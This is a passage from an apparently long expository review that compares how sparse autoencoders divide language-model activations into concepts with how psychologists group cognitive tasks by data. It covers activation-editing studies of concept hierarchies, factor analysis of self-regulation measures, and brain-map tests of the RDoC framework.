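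One of the paper's examples divides organisms into plants and animals, then plants into flowers and trees, and animals into birds and fish. An eigenvalue measures how much of the variation lies along a direction. With the measured rate of decline, the direction that separates plants from animals has an eigenvalue of about 2.7, and the direction that separates birds from fish has an eigenvalue of about 1.8. Broad distinctions come first because they account for more variation, but the calculation doesn't identify any one level as the level of concepts.

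Nava and Wyart tested the theory on many 15-word trees sampled from WordNet. In word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence, the main directions matched the predictions much better than when the words were shuffled. The same was true of Gemma 2B's output vectors, with or without whitening, so whitening cannot be the whole explanation. Vectors built only from the fitted co-occurrence statistics also reproduced Park and colleagues' near-right angles. Nava and Wyart conclude that a model can have this geometry without a special mechanism for hierarchies.

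### Editing a concept's parent

Output vectors show how a model represents single words at its last step, but not how it uses a hierarchy in earlier layers. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics in the middle layers of four models. For each level of a hierarchy, they fitted a linear map from the representation of a child, such as Osaka, to that of its parent, Japan. They then ran the map backwards to get a vector for each parent. They tested the maps on branches that they had not used for fitting. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

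They then used the vectors to edit activations. For example, at the word "Paris" in "Paris is part of", they subtracted the vector for France and added the one for Germany. An edit succeeded if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France.

A direction that reveals a concept's parent is not always one that the model uses. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors identified the correct parent in 52 to 93% of cases across domains, while edits succeeded in 35 to 67%. The gap was much larger in Qwen3 14B, an open model from Alibaba. On examples common to all four models, its organism vectors identified 80% of parents, but only 12% of the edits succeeded. Maps fitted in one domain also often identified parents in another, but edits based on them were much less successful.

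### One level, several levels or a continuum

Sakata and colleagues' successful edits are the strongest evidence here against the one-level hypothesis. If a model had only specific concepts, we wouldn't expect a map fitted on European and American places to give vectors that change the parents of Asian and African ones. The shared class component that Houghton and colleagues found is also evidence against the hypothesis, but it is weaker because they didn't test it with an intervention.

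The nested hypothesis fits these results better, although the concepts don't nest as neatly as in a tree diagram. Much of the difference between noun and verb uses is specific to individual words, and GPT-2 seems to have learned one syntactic category separately for different verb classes. The researchers also took their hierarchies from existing databases. Nava and Wyart showed that WordNet's tree fits better than a shuffled one, but another sensible tree might fit just as well.

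These experiments provide little evidence about the continuous hypothesis, because they use named concepts and don't test for activations between them. Their results are compatible with either a fixed boundary between mammals and birds or a gradual transition. Experiments that steer activations along manifolds do test intermediate points, but mainly for quantities and ordered scales.

### A causal test of a split

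None of these tests examines a split that an SAE has made. To test such a split, we need to find out whether the finer latents have separate effects on the model's behaviour. Suppose that a split like that of the base64 latent into latents for letters and digits occurs in a larger model. Let $d_L$ and $d_D$ be the unit decoder directions of the letter and digit latents.

Two measurements would separate the general concept of base64 from the finer distinction between its digits and letters. The odds that the model continues a base64 string depend on the general concept. If it does continue, the odds that the next character is a digit rather than a letter depend on the finer distinction.

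Setting each latent to zero in turn would not be enough, because both may carry the general base64 feature, just as the latent for "short" carries "starts with S". A better test edits the shared part and the difference separately:

$$s = \frac{d_L + d_D}{2}, \qquad \delta = \frac{d_L - d_D}{2}.$$

These two directions are perpendicular. Under Park and colleagues' definition, it should be possible to adjust a general concept without changing the odds among its subtypes. If edits along $s$ change only whether the string continues, and edits along $\delta$ change only the choice between digits and letters, the split matches a distinction the model uses. If edits along $\delta$ have no more effect than equally large edits in random directions, the SAE probably divided a single concept.

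Even if the effects are separate, the model could have a general base64 concept or only two specific ones. To find out, the researcher could estimate a general direction from base64 tokens other than digits and remove it at digit tokens. If the model then stops continuing the string, it relies on something that digits share with the other tokens, as the nested hypothesis predicts. If the model stops only when the removed direction was estimated from digits, it more likely has two separate concepts at one level.

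A split between algebra and geometry might have intermediate cases, unlike one between letters and digits. For such a split, the researcher should also check whether ordinary text produces activations between the two latents, and try dividing the same inputs in other places. The continuous hypothesis predicts intermediate activations, a gradual change in behaviour across them, and equally distinct effects for every division. If the model itself has a boundary there, the learned division should separate the effects better than the alternatives do.

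Sakata and colleagues came close to this test with their edits, but they measured only whether the new parent became more likely than the old one. After one successful edit, Llama 3.1 8B placed the Indian city of Silvassa in Japan. A test of nesting would also measure whether the model still placed Silvassa in Asia and now placed it in Eastern Asia.

A failed edit is harder to interpret than a successful one. Sakata and colleagues used only examples where the model could pick the correct parent in a multiple-choice question, so Qwen3 14B had the information even where the edits failed. The model may use that information in a form that a single direction doesn't capture. An edit along $\delta$ could fail for the same reason, so the researcher would need to try other kinds of edit and other behaviours before concluding that the model doesn't use the distinction.

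## What did studies find when they grouped human cognitive tasks by data instead of by textbook construct?

A researcher who tests whether a model separates mammals from birds has chosen that distinction in advance. Psychologists usually do the same with people. They start with a construct, which is a capacity or trait named by theory, such as working memory or self-control, and then design tasks to measure it. One working memory task has people repeat a list of digits, and another has them reproduce a sequence of positions on a screen.

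Tasks and constructs don't match one to one. *How to build a cognitive ontology* points out that different working-memory tasks may measure slightly different processes, and that a single task can be used to measure several constructs. Researchers use the Wisconsin card-sorting task, for example, to measure both working memory and task switching. In this task, people must work out a sorting rule that changes without warning.

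Research within one construct is unlikely to expose such problems. Psychologists who use only impulsivity measures may find that impulsivity has several parts, but they can hardly find that the category was a mistake. Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019), in *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, add that researchers have used correlations of the same size both to defend a construct and to reject it, because they had no correlations between different constructs for comparison. Researchers can instead give the same people a wide range of tasks and group the tasks by the results. This produces a data-driven cognitive ontology, a list of the kinds of mental capacity and how they relate.

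### Factors and trees from four tests

Suppose that a few hundred people take two memory tests, digit span and spatial span, and two tests of reaction speed. The memory scores correlate at 0.74 and the speed scores at 0.58, while each memory score correlates with each speed score at 0.34. Factor analysis explains such correlations by a few unobserved dimensions, called factors. It treats a person's standardised score on test $j$ as

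$$x_j = \sum_k \lambda_{jk} f_k + e_j ,$$

where $f_k$ is the person's position on factor $k$, the loading $\lambda_{jk}$ is how strongly the test depends on that factor, and $e_j$ is everything specific to the test, including noise. If the factors are uncorrelated and have a variance of one, the correlation between tests $i$ and $j$ is $\sum_k \lambda_{ik}\lambda_{jk}$.

Two factors are enough here, but the correlations don't determine which two. Both pairs in this table reproduce them.

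| Test | General ability | Memory versus speed | Memory | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit span | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Spatial span | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Reaction test 1 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| Reaction test 2 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.28 | 0.71 |

The first pair describes people by their general ability and by whether they are better at memory or speed, while the second describes them by memory and by speed. The second pair is the first rotated by 45 degrees. Any other angle would fit equally well, so the data determine the plane that the factors span but not the axes within it. Researchers usually choose a rotation in which each test loads mainly on one factor, because this makes the loadings easy to read.

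Hierarchical clustering groups the tests directly. It starts with each test in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, which produces a tree. If the distance between two tests is one minus their correlation, the two memory tests merge at a height of 0.26, the two speed tests merge at 0.42, and the two pairs merge with each other at 0.66. Cutting the tree at 0.2 leaves four groups, cutting it at 0.3 leaves three, at 0.5 two, and at 0.7 one. Choosing among these groupings requires a further rule.

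### Fifty-nine measures of self-regulation

Eisenberg and colleagues applied both methods to self-regulation, the ability to control one's behaviour in pursuit of long-term goals. They gave 37 tasks and 22 surveys to 522 adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Some measures concerned self-regulation, such as impulsivity, and others covered working memory, learning or personality. Together they yielded 193 scores, 129 from tasks and 64 from surveys. Within four months, 150 of the participants repeated all the measures so that the researchers could check how stable the scores were.

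Tasks and surveys had little in common. The battery measured some constructs, including impulsivity, with both tasks and surveys, so the two kinds of score should have correlated. But the correlations were weak, and attempts to predict each score from all the scores of the other kind failed. The researchers therefore analysed tasks and surveys separately.

Measures of risk-taking illustrate what psychologists call the jingle fallacy, the assumption that two measures concern the same thing because they share a name. In the angling risk task, a fishing game, each further cast puts the catch so far at risk. Scores on this task were unrelated to self-reported risk-taking and clustered with measures of working memory and decision-making. This supports an existing suspicion that such games measure how well people judge the odds rather than how much they like risk.

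To decide how many factors to keep, the researchers used the Bayesian information criterion,

$$\text{BIC} = p \ln n - 2 \ln L ,$$

where $p$ is the number of parameters, $n$ the number of people and $L$ the likelihood of the data under the model. Lower is better, so an extra factor has to improve the fit enough to pay for its parameters. The best solutions had five factors for tasks and 12 for surveys.

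These numbers depend partly on sample size. With 129 scores, going from five factors to six adds 124 free parameters. With 522 people, the sixth factor has to raise $\ln L$ by about 388, or 0.74 per person. With 5,000 people, an increase of 0.11 per person would be enough. A larger study of the same population could therefore justify more factors.

### What the task factors followed

Three of the five task factors matched the parts of a standard account of quick decisions, the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two thresholds, then responds. The drift rate $v$ is how fast the evidence builds up, and the threshold separation $a$ is how much of it the person requires. The non-decision time $t_0$ covers everything else, such as seeing the stimulus and pressing the key. For someone with no initial bias, and with the noise set to a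 standard level,

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-av}}, \qquad \text{mean response time} = t_0 + \frac{a}{2v}\tanh\frac{av}{2}.$$

If $v = 1$, raising $a$ from 2 to 3 increases accuracy from 88% to 95%, but the average decision takes 1.36 seconds instead of 0.76. A slow person may therefore be cautious rather than bad at processing the evidence.

Eisenberg and colleagues found that drift rates from many tasks grouped into one factor, which they named Speeded Information Processing. Thresholds grouped into a second factor, Caution, and non-decision times into a third, Perception/Response. So people who were cautious in one speeded task tended to be cautious in others, even when psychologists had designed the tasks to measure different constructs.

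Only scores for temporal discounting, the preference for a smaller reward now over a larger one later, loaded on a fourth factor, and they loaded on no other. The last factor, Strategic Information Processing, combined scores meant to measure working memory, general intelligence, risk-taking and introspection. The tasks that produced these scores generally took longer and allowed people to use a strategy.

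Neither working memory nor self-control had a factor of its own. Eisenberg and colleagues warn against concluding too much from this, because the axes come from a rotation chosen for readability. In the four-test example, general ability has an axis in one rotation and none in the other, though the people are the same. A construct without an axis may still appear as a cluster of measures.

### Clusters, and a branch for self-control

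The researchers then built a tree for each set of scores, using the distances between the scores' factor loadings. They divided each tree into clusters with an algorithm that adapts the cut to the shape of each branch, rather than cutting the whole tree at one height. This produced 15 clusters of task scores and 12 of survey scores.

Many task clusters were subdivisions of a factor. In a stop-signal task, people press a key on most trials but have to cancel the response when a signal appears. The trials without a signal resemble any other choice task, yet their thresholds clustered separately from those in other speeded tasks. People apparently adopt a different level of caution when they may have to stop. Measures of conflict also formed a cluster. One of these is the Stroop effect, in which people name an ink color more slowly when the word conflicts with it, such as "red" printed in blue.

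Working memory did not form a cluster either. Its measures fell into two neighbouring clusters, with verbal tasks such as digit span in one and spatial span in the other. Four more clusters were too mixed to name. The clusters were moderately sensitive to small changes in the factor loadings, and some scores changed cluster more readily than others. The researchers advise readers to treat the clusters with caution.

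The survey results fit the textbook constructs much better. Most of the 12 survey factors matched an existing scale or a few closely related ones. The sensation-seeking factor, for example, drew on four questionnaires. Some factors were new combinations, such as Goal-Directedness, which joined goal-setting, self-control, grit and attention to the future.

The survey tree had a branch for self-control, which contained one cluster mainly about impulsivity and another about long-term goals, including grit and beliefs about willpower. Eisenberg and colleagues consider self-control a reasonable higher-level construct in this limited sense. Whether it appears as a single group depends on how high the tree is cut, since a lower cut splits it into the two clusters. It also depends on the kind of measure, since the task scores had no corresponding branch.

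### Predicting behaviour outside the laboratory

A construct could still be useful if it predicted how people live, and self-regulation supposedly affects health, money and education. Eisenberg and colleagues condensed the participants' reports about their lives into eight outcomes, including binge drinking, smoking, obesity, mental health and income. They predicted each outcome from the factor scores and always tested their models on people whose data they had not used to fit them.

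The survey factors explained 10% of the variance on average, ranging from 3% to 29%. The task factors explained 1% on average and at most 6%. Adding tasks to surveys made a noticeable difference only for income and life milestones.

Part of the surveys' advantage may be artificial, because the outcomes were also self-reported. People who drink heavily may describe themselves as impulsive because they know how much they drink. The survey factor would then indirectly measure drinking rather than a trait that leads to it.

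The survey factors that predicted outcomes also differed between outcomes. Emotional Control alone predicted mental health, while a combination of four other factors, including sensitivity to reward and willingness to take social risks, predicted binge drinking. A single capacity for self-regulation should have contributed to all of the outcomes. Eisenberg and colleagues concluded from this, and from the gap between tasks and surveys, that self-regulation is not a coherent construct. They doubt that any one trait explains success at long-term goals across different situations, though they do not deny that people have systems for functions such as delay discounting or monitoring conflict.

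### Would better measurement restore the constructs?

An obvious objection is that the tasks were too noisy to reveal the constructs behind them. Reliability is the agreement between a person's scores on two occasions, with 1 for perfect agreement. In the retest, it averaged 0.80 for survey scores and only 0.45 for task scores. Noise weakens correlations according to the formula

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_x R_y},$$

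where $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. With average reliabilities, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.48 between two surveys but as only 0.27 between two tasks. Surveys may therefore have reproduced known constructs more clearly partly because they are better instruments. The factors explained 58% of the variance in survey scores and 23% in task scores, but after correction for unreliability the figures were 86% and 68%.

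Noise is a weaker explanation for the gap between tasks and surveys. If the true correlation between an average task and an average survey were 0.5, the measured correlation would still be 0.30, so a strong relationship should have shown up at least partly in the data.

It also doesn't explain why tasks predicted so little. Combining several scores averages out their noise. By the standard formula, five measures of the same thing with a reliability of 0.45 each have a combined reliability of

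$$\frac{5 \times 0.45}{1 + 4 \times 0.45} \approx 0.80 .$$

The task factors were more reliable than the separate scores, but they still explained almost none of the variance in the outcomes. The tasks may measure functions that have little to do with these outcomes, or behaviour in artificial experiments may not carry over to ordinary life.

The objection has some merit for the missing constructs, however. Discounting scores and drift-diffusion model parameters were much more reliable than many other task scores, and four of the five task factors correspond to these measures. A real construct with noisier measures might not produce a factor in the same data.

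The choice of tasks also affects the results, because factor analysis can find a dimension only if several scores share it. In one personality survey, the Agreeableness factor depended on a single questionnaire and disappeared without it. Shared dimensions were easier to find among the drift-diffusion parameters because the researchers could estimate the same parameters in many speeded tasks.

A narrow battery can also produce a construct that would not appear in a wider one. Psychologists use stop-signal tasks to estimate how quickly a person can cancel a response, which they usually interpret as response inhibition. In this wider battery, the estimates loaded on the same factor as non-decision time. Eisenberg and colleagues suggest that a battery of only stopping measures would probably have produced a robust factor, which researchers would have named response inhibition.

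Other batteries do produce factors close to textbook constructs. Eich, Parker and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an ontology of cognitive processes and their neural substrates*, gave adults under 40 12 tasks that psychologists regard as tests of different domains. Performance fell into four factors: episodic memory, reasoning, processing speed and vocabulary. But a battery assembled from tests of known domains is more likely to reproduce those domains than one assembled to question them.

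Researchers can also use data to select tasks. Bissett, Eisenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive tasks, anatomical MRI, and functional MRI data*, used an algorithm to choose a small set of tasks that best reconstructed the results of the large battery. They then scanned 103 people who performed nine tasks, and released the data. The algorithm could choose only among tasks that psychologists had already invented, so this method reduces the influence of textbook constructs without removing it.

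### An expert map of mental functions

Researchers have also grouped tasks by brain-scan data to test a map of mental functions drawn up by experts. The map comes from the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) project, which the US National Institute of Mental Health began in 2009. Cuthbert and Insel (2013), in *Toward the future of psychiatric diagnosis*, explain that psychiatric diagnoses rely on symptoms and do not adequately reflect the underlying systems of brain and behaviour. RDoC instead approaches mental illness through disruptions in normal functions such as attention or reward learning. Researchers are to define these functions by both observable behaviour and neurobiological measures, according to *Revisiting the seven pillars of RDoC* (Morris, Sanislow and colleagues, 2022).

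RDoC has six domains. Negative valence covers responses to threat and loss, and positive valence covers reward and motivation. The other four are cognitive systems, social processes, arousal and regulation, and sensorimotor systems. Each domain contains narrower constructs, such as working memory within cognitive systems.

Beam, Potts and colleagues (2021), in *A data-driven framework for mapping domains of human neurobiology*, compared this scheme with groups derived from 18,155 brain-imaging articles. Most of the articles used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood flow that accompany brain activity. The researchers recorded which of 118 brain structures each article reported as active and which of 1,683 terms for mental functions and tasks it used. They measured the association between term $t$ and structure $s$ by

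$$\text{PMI}(t,s) = \log \frac{p(t,s)}{p(t)\,p(s)},$$

where $p$ is the share of articles that contain the term, the structure or both. If a term appears in 1% of articles and a structure in 10%, chance alone would bring them together in 0.1%. If they actually occur together in 0.5%, the ratio is 5.

Beam and colleagues then divided the brain structures into $k$ groups with similar associations and assigned each group the terms most consistently associated with it. As with the width of an SAE, the researcher sets $k$. They tried every value from 2 to 50 and scored the results on three criteria: how well terms and structures predicted each other in new articles, how distinct the groups were, and how well each group represented the individual articles assigned to it. The combined score peaked at $k$ = 6, 8 and 22.

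With six groups, memory and emotion share one domain. With eight, this domain splits into memory, centred on the hippocampus, and emotion, centred on the amygdala. With 22, memory splits again, into groups for recall and encoding and for semantic and episodic memory. The method calculated each solution separately, so the finer groups did not have to fit inside the broader ones.

Beam and colleagues say that no set of domains is optimal, because the usefulness of a grouping depends on its purpose. For the comparison with RDoC, they used six domains: memory, reward, cognition, vision, manipulation and language. Stanford HAI's *A Data-Driven Approach to Understanding How the Brain Works* (2022) notes that emotion is absent from this list. But emotion appears once $k$ reaches 8, so its absence from the list is poor evidence that it lacks a distinct basis in the brain.

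In articles the researchers had held back, the six data-driven groups linked mental functions to brain structures more reliably than the RDoC domains did. The groups were also more distinct from one another, but not clearly better at representing individual articles. RDoC scored well above chance on all three criteria. Both systems generally outperformed the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual, psychiatry's standard list of disorders, although the manual's categories were more distinct than RDoC's.

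The data still reflected textbook constructs, since the terms came from articles whose authors had already chosen what to study and how to describe it. When Beam and colleagues built groups from the terms alone, those groups resembled RDoC and the diagnostic manual more closely than groups that also used brain locations. The locations therefore added information that the vocabulary lacked, but they were biased too, because researchers often look for activity where they expect it.

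### Factor analysis of brain maps

Articles usually list only the peaks of brain activity. An activation map gives a value for every part of the brain, which allows a more detailed comparison, but it also reflects how a particular laboratory ran its experiment. Across a large sample of such maps, the study a map came from explained close to half of the variance in activation patterns. The type of task explained more than the supposed cognitive process did, and four patterns derived from the data explained more than all the conventional categories combined. Different studies also tend to use different tasks, so the variance explained by study is not all nuisance variance, but maps can still group together because they come from the same laboratory or the same participants.

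Quah, Jo and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria framework*, partly accounted for this problem. They used 84 maps from 19 studies with 6,192 participants, and left out maps from a large project whose participants had all done the same tasks, because those maps were too similar. They derived their factors from 37 maps, chosen to cover five of the RDoC domains more evenly and to overlap less in their source studies. No map in the collection fitted the sixth domain, arousal and regulation.

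Their factor analysis treated each map as a test and each of 347 brain regions as a person taking it, so two maps correlate if they show high and low activity in the same regions. The researchers compared factors that followed the RDoC domains with eight factors derived from the maps. They tried each set with and without a general factor shared by all maps.

Of the 37 maps, 32 loaded substantially on the RDoC factor for their own domain, but a model with eight data-driven factors and a general factor fitted better. Maps of sensorimotor tasks stayed together on a single factor, while those of cognitive tasks spread over several. Quah and colleagues propose dividing the cognitive domain, perhaps into attention, working memory, semantic processing and perception, and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others think).

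A model derived from the data has an unfair advantage when tested on the same data, so the researchers also tested it on the 47 maps they had set aside. The data-driven model with a general factor again fitted best on most measures, though it tied with the RDoC model that had a general factor on one measure that penalises complexity. The data-driven model without a general factor had looked best on the original maps once complexity was taken into account. It did unexpectedly badly on the new ones, and the researchers could not find out why, but it beat RDoC on another 36 maps reconstructed from published peaks.

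The general factor may reflect the experiments as much as the mind. It was strongest in visual regions, and most fMRI tasks use pictures or text. Only two of the 37 maps did not load on it, and both came from tasks in which people pressed a button after hearing a sound. Quah and colleagues accept that the factor probably mixes visual processing with activity common to all tasks. They also say that even their best model had a less than optimal fit.

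Averages over many people could hide differences between individuals, so Quah, Madsen and colleagues fitted separate models to each person in a follow-up, *Refining RDoC Using Individual-Level Task fMRI Factor Models Reveals Reproducible Brain-wide Motifs*. They analysed 24 maps per person, from seven tasks, for 741 people divided into two cohorts. Data-driven models outperformed the RDoC models in both cohorts, including when they tested factors from one cohort in the other.

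The data-driven models fit better than RDoC, but still not well. In the first cohort, the comparative fit index, for which 1 is perfect, averaged 0.79 for the data-driven models and 0.61 for RDoC. The usual rule of thumb for an acceptable model is at least 0.90. The follow-up used only seven tasks, so it also covers a narrower range of mental functions than the earlier work.

People whose brain activity more closely matched certain shared patterns did slightly better at working memory and relational reasoning, with regression coefficients of about 0.1. The data-driven groups are thus weakly related to behaviour, as they were in the study of self-regulation.

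### When data-driven groupings disagree

Different analyses arrive at different replacements for the textbook constructs, which we would not expect if those constructs were simply wrong and the data revealed the right ones. Working memory has no factor in Eisenberg and colleagues' task battery, but it is one of the eight factors that Quah and colleagues derived from brain maps. In Beam and colleagues' results, emotion has its own domain at one value of $k$ and shares a domain with memory at another.

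We should expect some of this disagreement, because the analyses compare different things. Eisenberg and colleagues grouped scores together if the same people did well on them, while Quah and colleagues grouped tasks together if they activated the same brain regions. Two tasks could use the same regions even if skill at one was a poor predictor of skill at the other.

The two kinds of similarity are related, however. *Neuroimaging evidence for a network sampling theory of individual differences* measured how similar 12 tasks were in the test scores of more than 60,000 people. Pairs of tasks that were more similar by this measure also tended to activate more similar parts of the brain, with a correlation of 0.63. Eich and colleagues likewise report four groups in both their participants' performance and their brain activity. This agreement is hard to explain if the groups come only from the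 method of analysis.

Textbook constructs also have some predictive value. *Predicting brain activation maps for arbitrary tasks with cognitive encoding models* described 44 tasks by the mental functions they are thought to involve, using the Cognitive Atlas, an existing catalogue of constructs. Models trained on 42 of the tasks could use these descriptions to predict a person's brain activity during the other two. The catalogue must therefore bear some relation to how the brain works, but its categories may not be the best available.

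Brain data can't provide a neutral way to choose between the groupings, because identifying the relevant mechanisms already requires an understanding of how tasks elicit mental capacities, as *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms* (2022) argues. The number of groups can change even when the tasks, the method and the kind of data stay the same. In the individual-level follow-up, Quah, Madsen and colleagues grouped the factors from all participants in each cohort by similarity. They found four groups in one cohort and five in the other, because one of the four had split in two. The other three had correlations above 0.99 between cohorts.

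## How far does the comparison with human cognition hold?

A group of brain factors that splits in one cohort but not in another looks much like a latent that splits in a wider dictionary. No published work seems to have compared SAE features with data-driven groupings of human tasks point by point. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It uses the history of neuroscience to work out what findings about a network's parts can establish, and warns that every such finding depends partly on how researchers measure. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, an online assessment of SAE features, applies standards that psychologists use to judge constructs. Davies and Khakzar (2024) relate interpretability to cognitive science in general. The parallel with task batteries is therefore only an analogy, and it holds better at some points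 than others.

### Four likenesses

| SAE research | Studies of human cognition | Where the likeness is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the dictionary | Height of the cut through a tree | Groups from one tree always nest, but latents from different widths often don't |
| Unstable latents in a stable subspace | Arbitrary rotation of factors | Many latents are stable |
| Choice of training text | Choice of battery | Psychological theory shapes the battery more than the text |
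| Labels for latents | Textbook constructs | A latent exists before its label, but a construct usually comes before its tasks |

A wider dictionary and a lower cut through a hierarchy both give more and narrower groups. Beam and colleagues' choice of $k$ is more like dictionary width than cut height, because neither $k$ nor width requires finer groups to nest inside broader ones. Psychologists also have rules for when to stop adding factors, such as the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each extra one. Ordinary SAE training has no such rule, since its loss has no term for the number of latents.

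Factor rotation has something in common with the sparsity penalty. In *An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, Bottazzi Schenone, Iannaccio and colleagues (2026) describe a trade-off between sparse loadings and the share of common variance that the factors explain. They propose choosing a solution by the geometric mean of the two. The SAE loss similarly balances sparsity against reconstruction.

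In the earlier example of two memory tests and two speed tests, rotating the axes from general ability and "memory versus speed" to separate axes for memory and speed leaves the sum of the squared loadings unchanged but lowers the sum of their absolute values from 4.40 to 3.96. An SAE penalises the sum of absolute values in its latents' activations. Minimising that sum for the loadings would rotate the axes further, until one passed through the two memory tests and the sum reached about 3.8. So even among rules that favour readable loadings, the choice of rule affects the final position of the axes.

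Eisenberg and colleagues found that their factor loadings changed little when they resampled their participants. This suggests that noise has little effect on the loadings, but it doesn't show that the axes are real, because the same rule applied to similar data tends to choose similar axes. The same caution applies to latents that recur across seeds.

However, rotation does not change the fit of a factor model, but it can change the fit of an SAE. If features seldom occur together, the activations lie along separate directions, and latents that point elsewhere need more activity to reconstruct them. This may be why so many latents recur with nearly every seed. The comparison with rotation best suits the unstable latents, which are a small minority in some dictionaries and almost half in others.

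In both fields, the results also depend on the data. A battery of only stopping tasks would probably have produced a factor for response inhibition, and an SAE rarely has a latent for something that seldom appears in its training text. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) gives a clear example from models trained on the gene activity of single cells. Training the SAE on cells from several tissues raised the biological coherence of the results by 16 percentage points, although the model being studied was unchanged. But psychologists design each task with some construct in mind, while nobody sorts an SAE's training text by concept, so human categories enter mainly afterwards, when someone labels the latents.

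A label can be wrong even when the latent is informative. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, examined the latents that fire on "growing" in a sentence from *Moby Dick* about growing grim about the mouth. The automatic label for one latent mentioned physical actions that involve force or effort, which hardly fits the passage. But the latent's strongest examples were verbs used with parts of the body, as in "his knees flexed", which does fit. The mistaken label resembles the one psychologists gave a fishing game when they called it a test of risk-taking.

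Grindrod also warns against treating accurate reconstruction as evidence that the parts are meaningful. Suppose we print every English word on its own sheet and cut each sheet into ten columns. Some columns would recur in many words, and we could use them to rebuild those words perfectly, but we would learn nothing about meaning from them. Interpretable latents are better evidence of meaningful parts than these columns are, though the earlier results with random encoders limit how much better.

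### Differences between people and differences between inputs

Eisenberg and colleagues' factors describe how people differ from one another, whereas an SAE's latents describe how one model's activations differ from one input to the next. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, use typing to show why this difference matters. Suppose three typists average 40, 60 and 80 words a minute and make 6, 4 and 2 errors a page, and each makes one more error a page when typing 10 words a minute faster than usual. Between typists the pattern is reversed, and an extra 10 words a minute goes with one fewer error, because better typists are both faster and more accurate.

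The same problem affects factors. Let person $i$'s score on test $j$ on day $t$ be

$$x_{ij}(t) = \lambda_j g_i + w_{ij}(t),$$

where $g_i$ is the person's general ability, which stays constant, and $w_{ij}(t)$ is a small daily fluctuation. If we test many people on one day, differences in $g_i$ make all the tests correlate, and factor analysis finds a general factor. If we test one person on many days, $g_i$ never changes, so it can't explain why any two of that person's scores rise and fall together. Those correlations depend on $w_{ij}(t)$. One person's memory and speed might both follow how well they slept, while another's might vary independently.

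According to Borsboom and Haslbeck, Molenaar showed in 2004 that results from one level carry over to the other only under ergodicity, which requires that each person's statistical pattern stay the same over time and that the same process govern everyone. Psychological data rarely meet this condition. Molenaar points out in *On the relation between person-oriented and subject-specific approaches* that standard factor analysis and cluster analysis both study variation between individuals, so this limitation applies to both methods used on the self-regulation battery.

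Psychologists disagree about whether such a factor can still be a cause. In 2003, Borsboom and two colleagues held that differences in a factor can cause differences in test scores between people, even if the factor has no causal role in any one person. Weinberger (2015) objected that a factor can be a cause only if it acts within individuals. Borsboom discusses the 2003 position in *What is causal about individual differences?* and credits Weinberger with spelling out how strong the assumptions behind these models are. On either view, we need further evidence before treating a factor that fits a population as part of anyone's mind.

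The absence of a factor is equally hard to interpret. If everyone had exactly the same working memory, it would produce no factor. Similarly, an SAE may have no latent for a feature that is equally active on every input, because the decoder's constant term can represent it.

With an SAE, researchers don't have to infer an individual's state from population data. When a latent fires, it describes the state of one model on one token, and researchers can test whether that state affects the output. But they can still make a similar mistake by pooling the data in the wrong way. Documents that mention Monday often mention Tuesday too, so the latents for the two days may be positively correlated across documents and look like related concepts. The same latents don't fire on the same token, so in token-level data they look like alternatives.

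The brain-map studies are closer to SAE research than the task battery is. In their follow-up, Quah, Madsen and colleagues modelled how activity varied across regions and tasks within each person's brain. Data-driven factors still fitted better than the expert categories, so the human evidence against those categories doesn't depend entirely on differences between people.

In AI research, the direct counterpart of a task battery would be a set of tests given to many models. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) supplies constructs for such tests by adapting categories of human cognition to observable model behaviour. For example, it drops fine motor control and divides language into semantic and pragmatic competence. Factor analysis could show whether test scores group as these categories predict. But the factors would describe differences between models and need not correspond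 to features inside any one model.

### Few factors and many latents

Factor analysis reduces many variables to a few. Eisenberg and colleagues, for example, reduced 129 task scores to five factors, about one for every 26 scores. By contrast, an SAE as Chanin defines it has at least as many latents as the activation has dimensions, and the widest of the GPT-2 dictionaries has 128 times as many.

Factor analysis and SAEs therefore tend to make opposite mistakes. With only five factors, separate capacities may have to share one, so the lack of a factor for working memory is weak evidence that it isn't a separate capacity. With 98,304 latents, an SAE has room for combinations such as "blue square", so a latent for a combination is weak evidence that the model treats it as a unit. Grindrod argues that tens of millions of features, far more than there are words in the vocabulary, take us further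 from a list of basic meanings. Narrow SAE dictionaries err more like factor analysis, because hedging mixes several features into one latent.

An SAE also faces an ambiguity that factor analysis largely avoids. Let the columns of $D$ be the decoder directions, and suppose that the latent activations $z$ reconstruct an activation exactly, so that $Dz = h$, leaving out the constant term. If $Dv = 0$ for some other list of numbers $v$, then

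$$D(z + v) = h$$

as well. A dictionary with 98,304 directions in 768 dimensions has at least 97,536 independent choices of $v$. One of them might turn off the latents for "blue" and "square" and turn on the one for "blue square". Even with a fixed dictionary, the encoder and the sparsity penalty have to choose among many descriptions of the same activation. With five factors and 129 scores, by contrast, there is little room for this once the researcher has chosen the axes, although noise makes each person's position uncertain.

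Factors also apply to everyone, since each person has some level of caution or processing speed, whereas most latents are off on most inputs. We can therefore specify which inputs a latent should fire on, as Chanin and colleagues did for first letters, but we can't do the same for a factor like Caution.

### A system that researchers can copy and change

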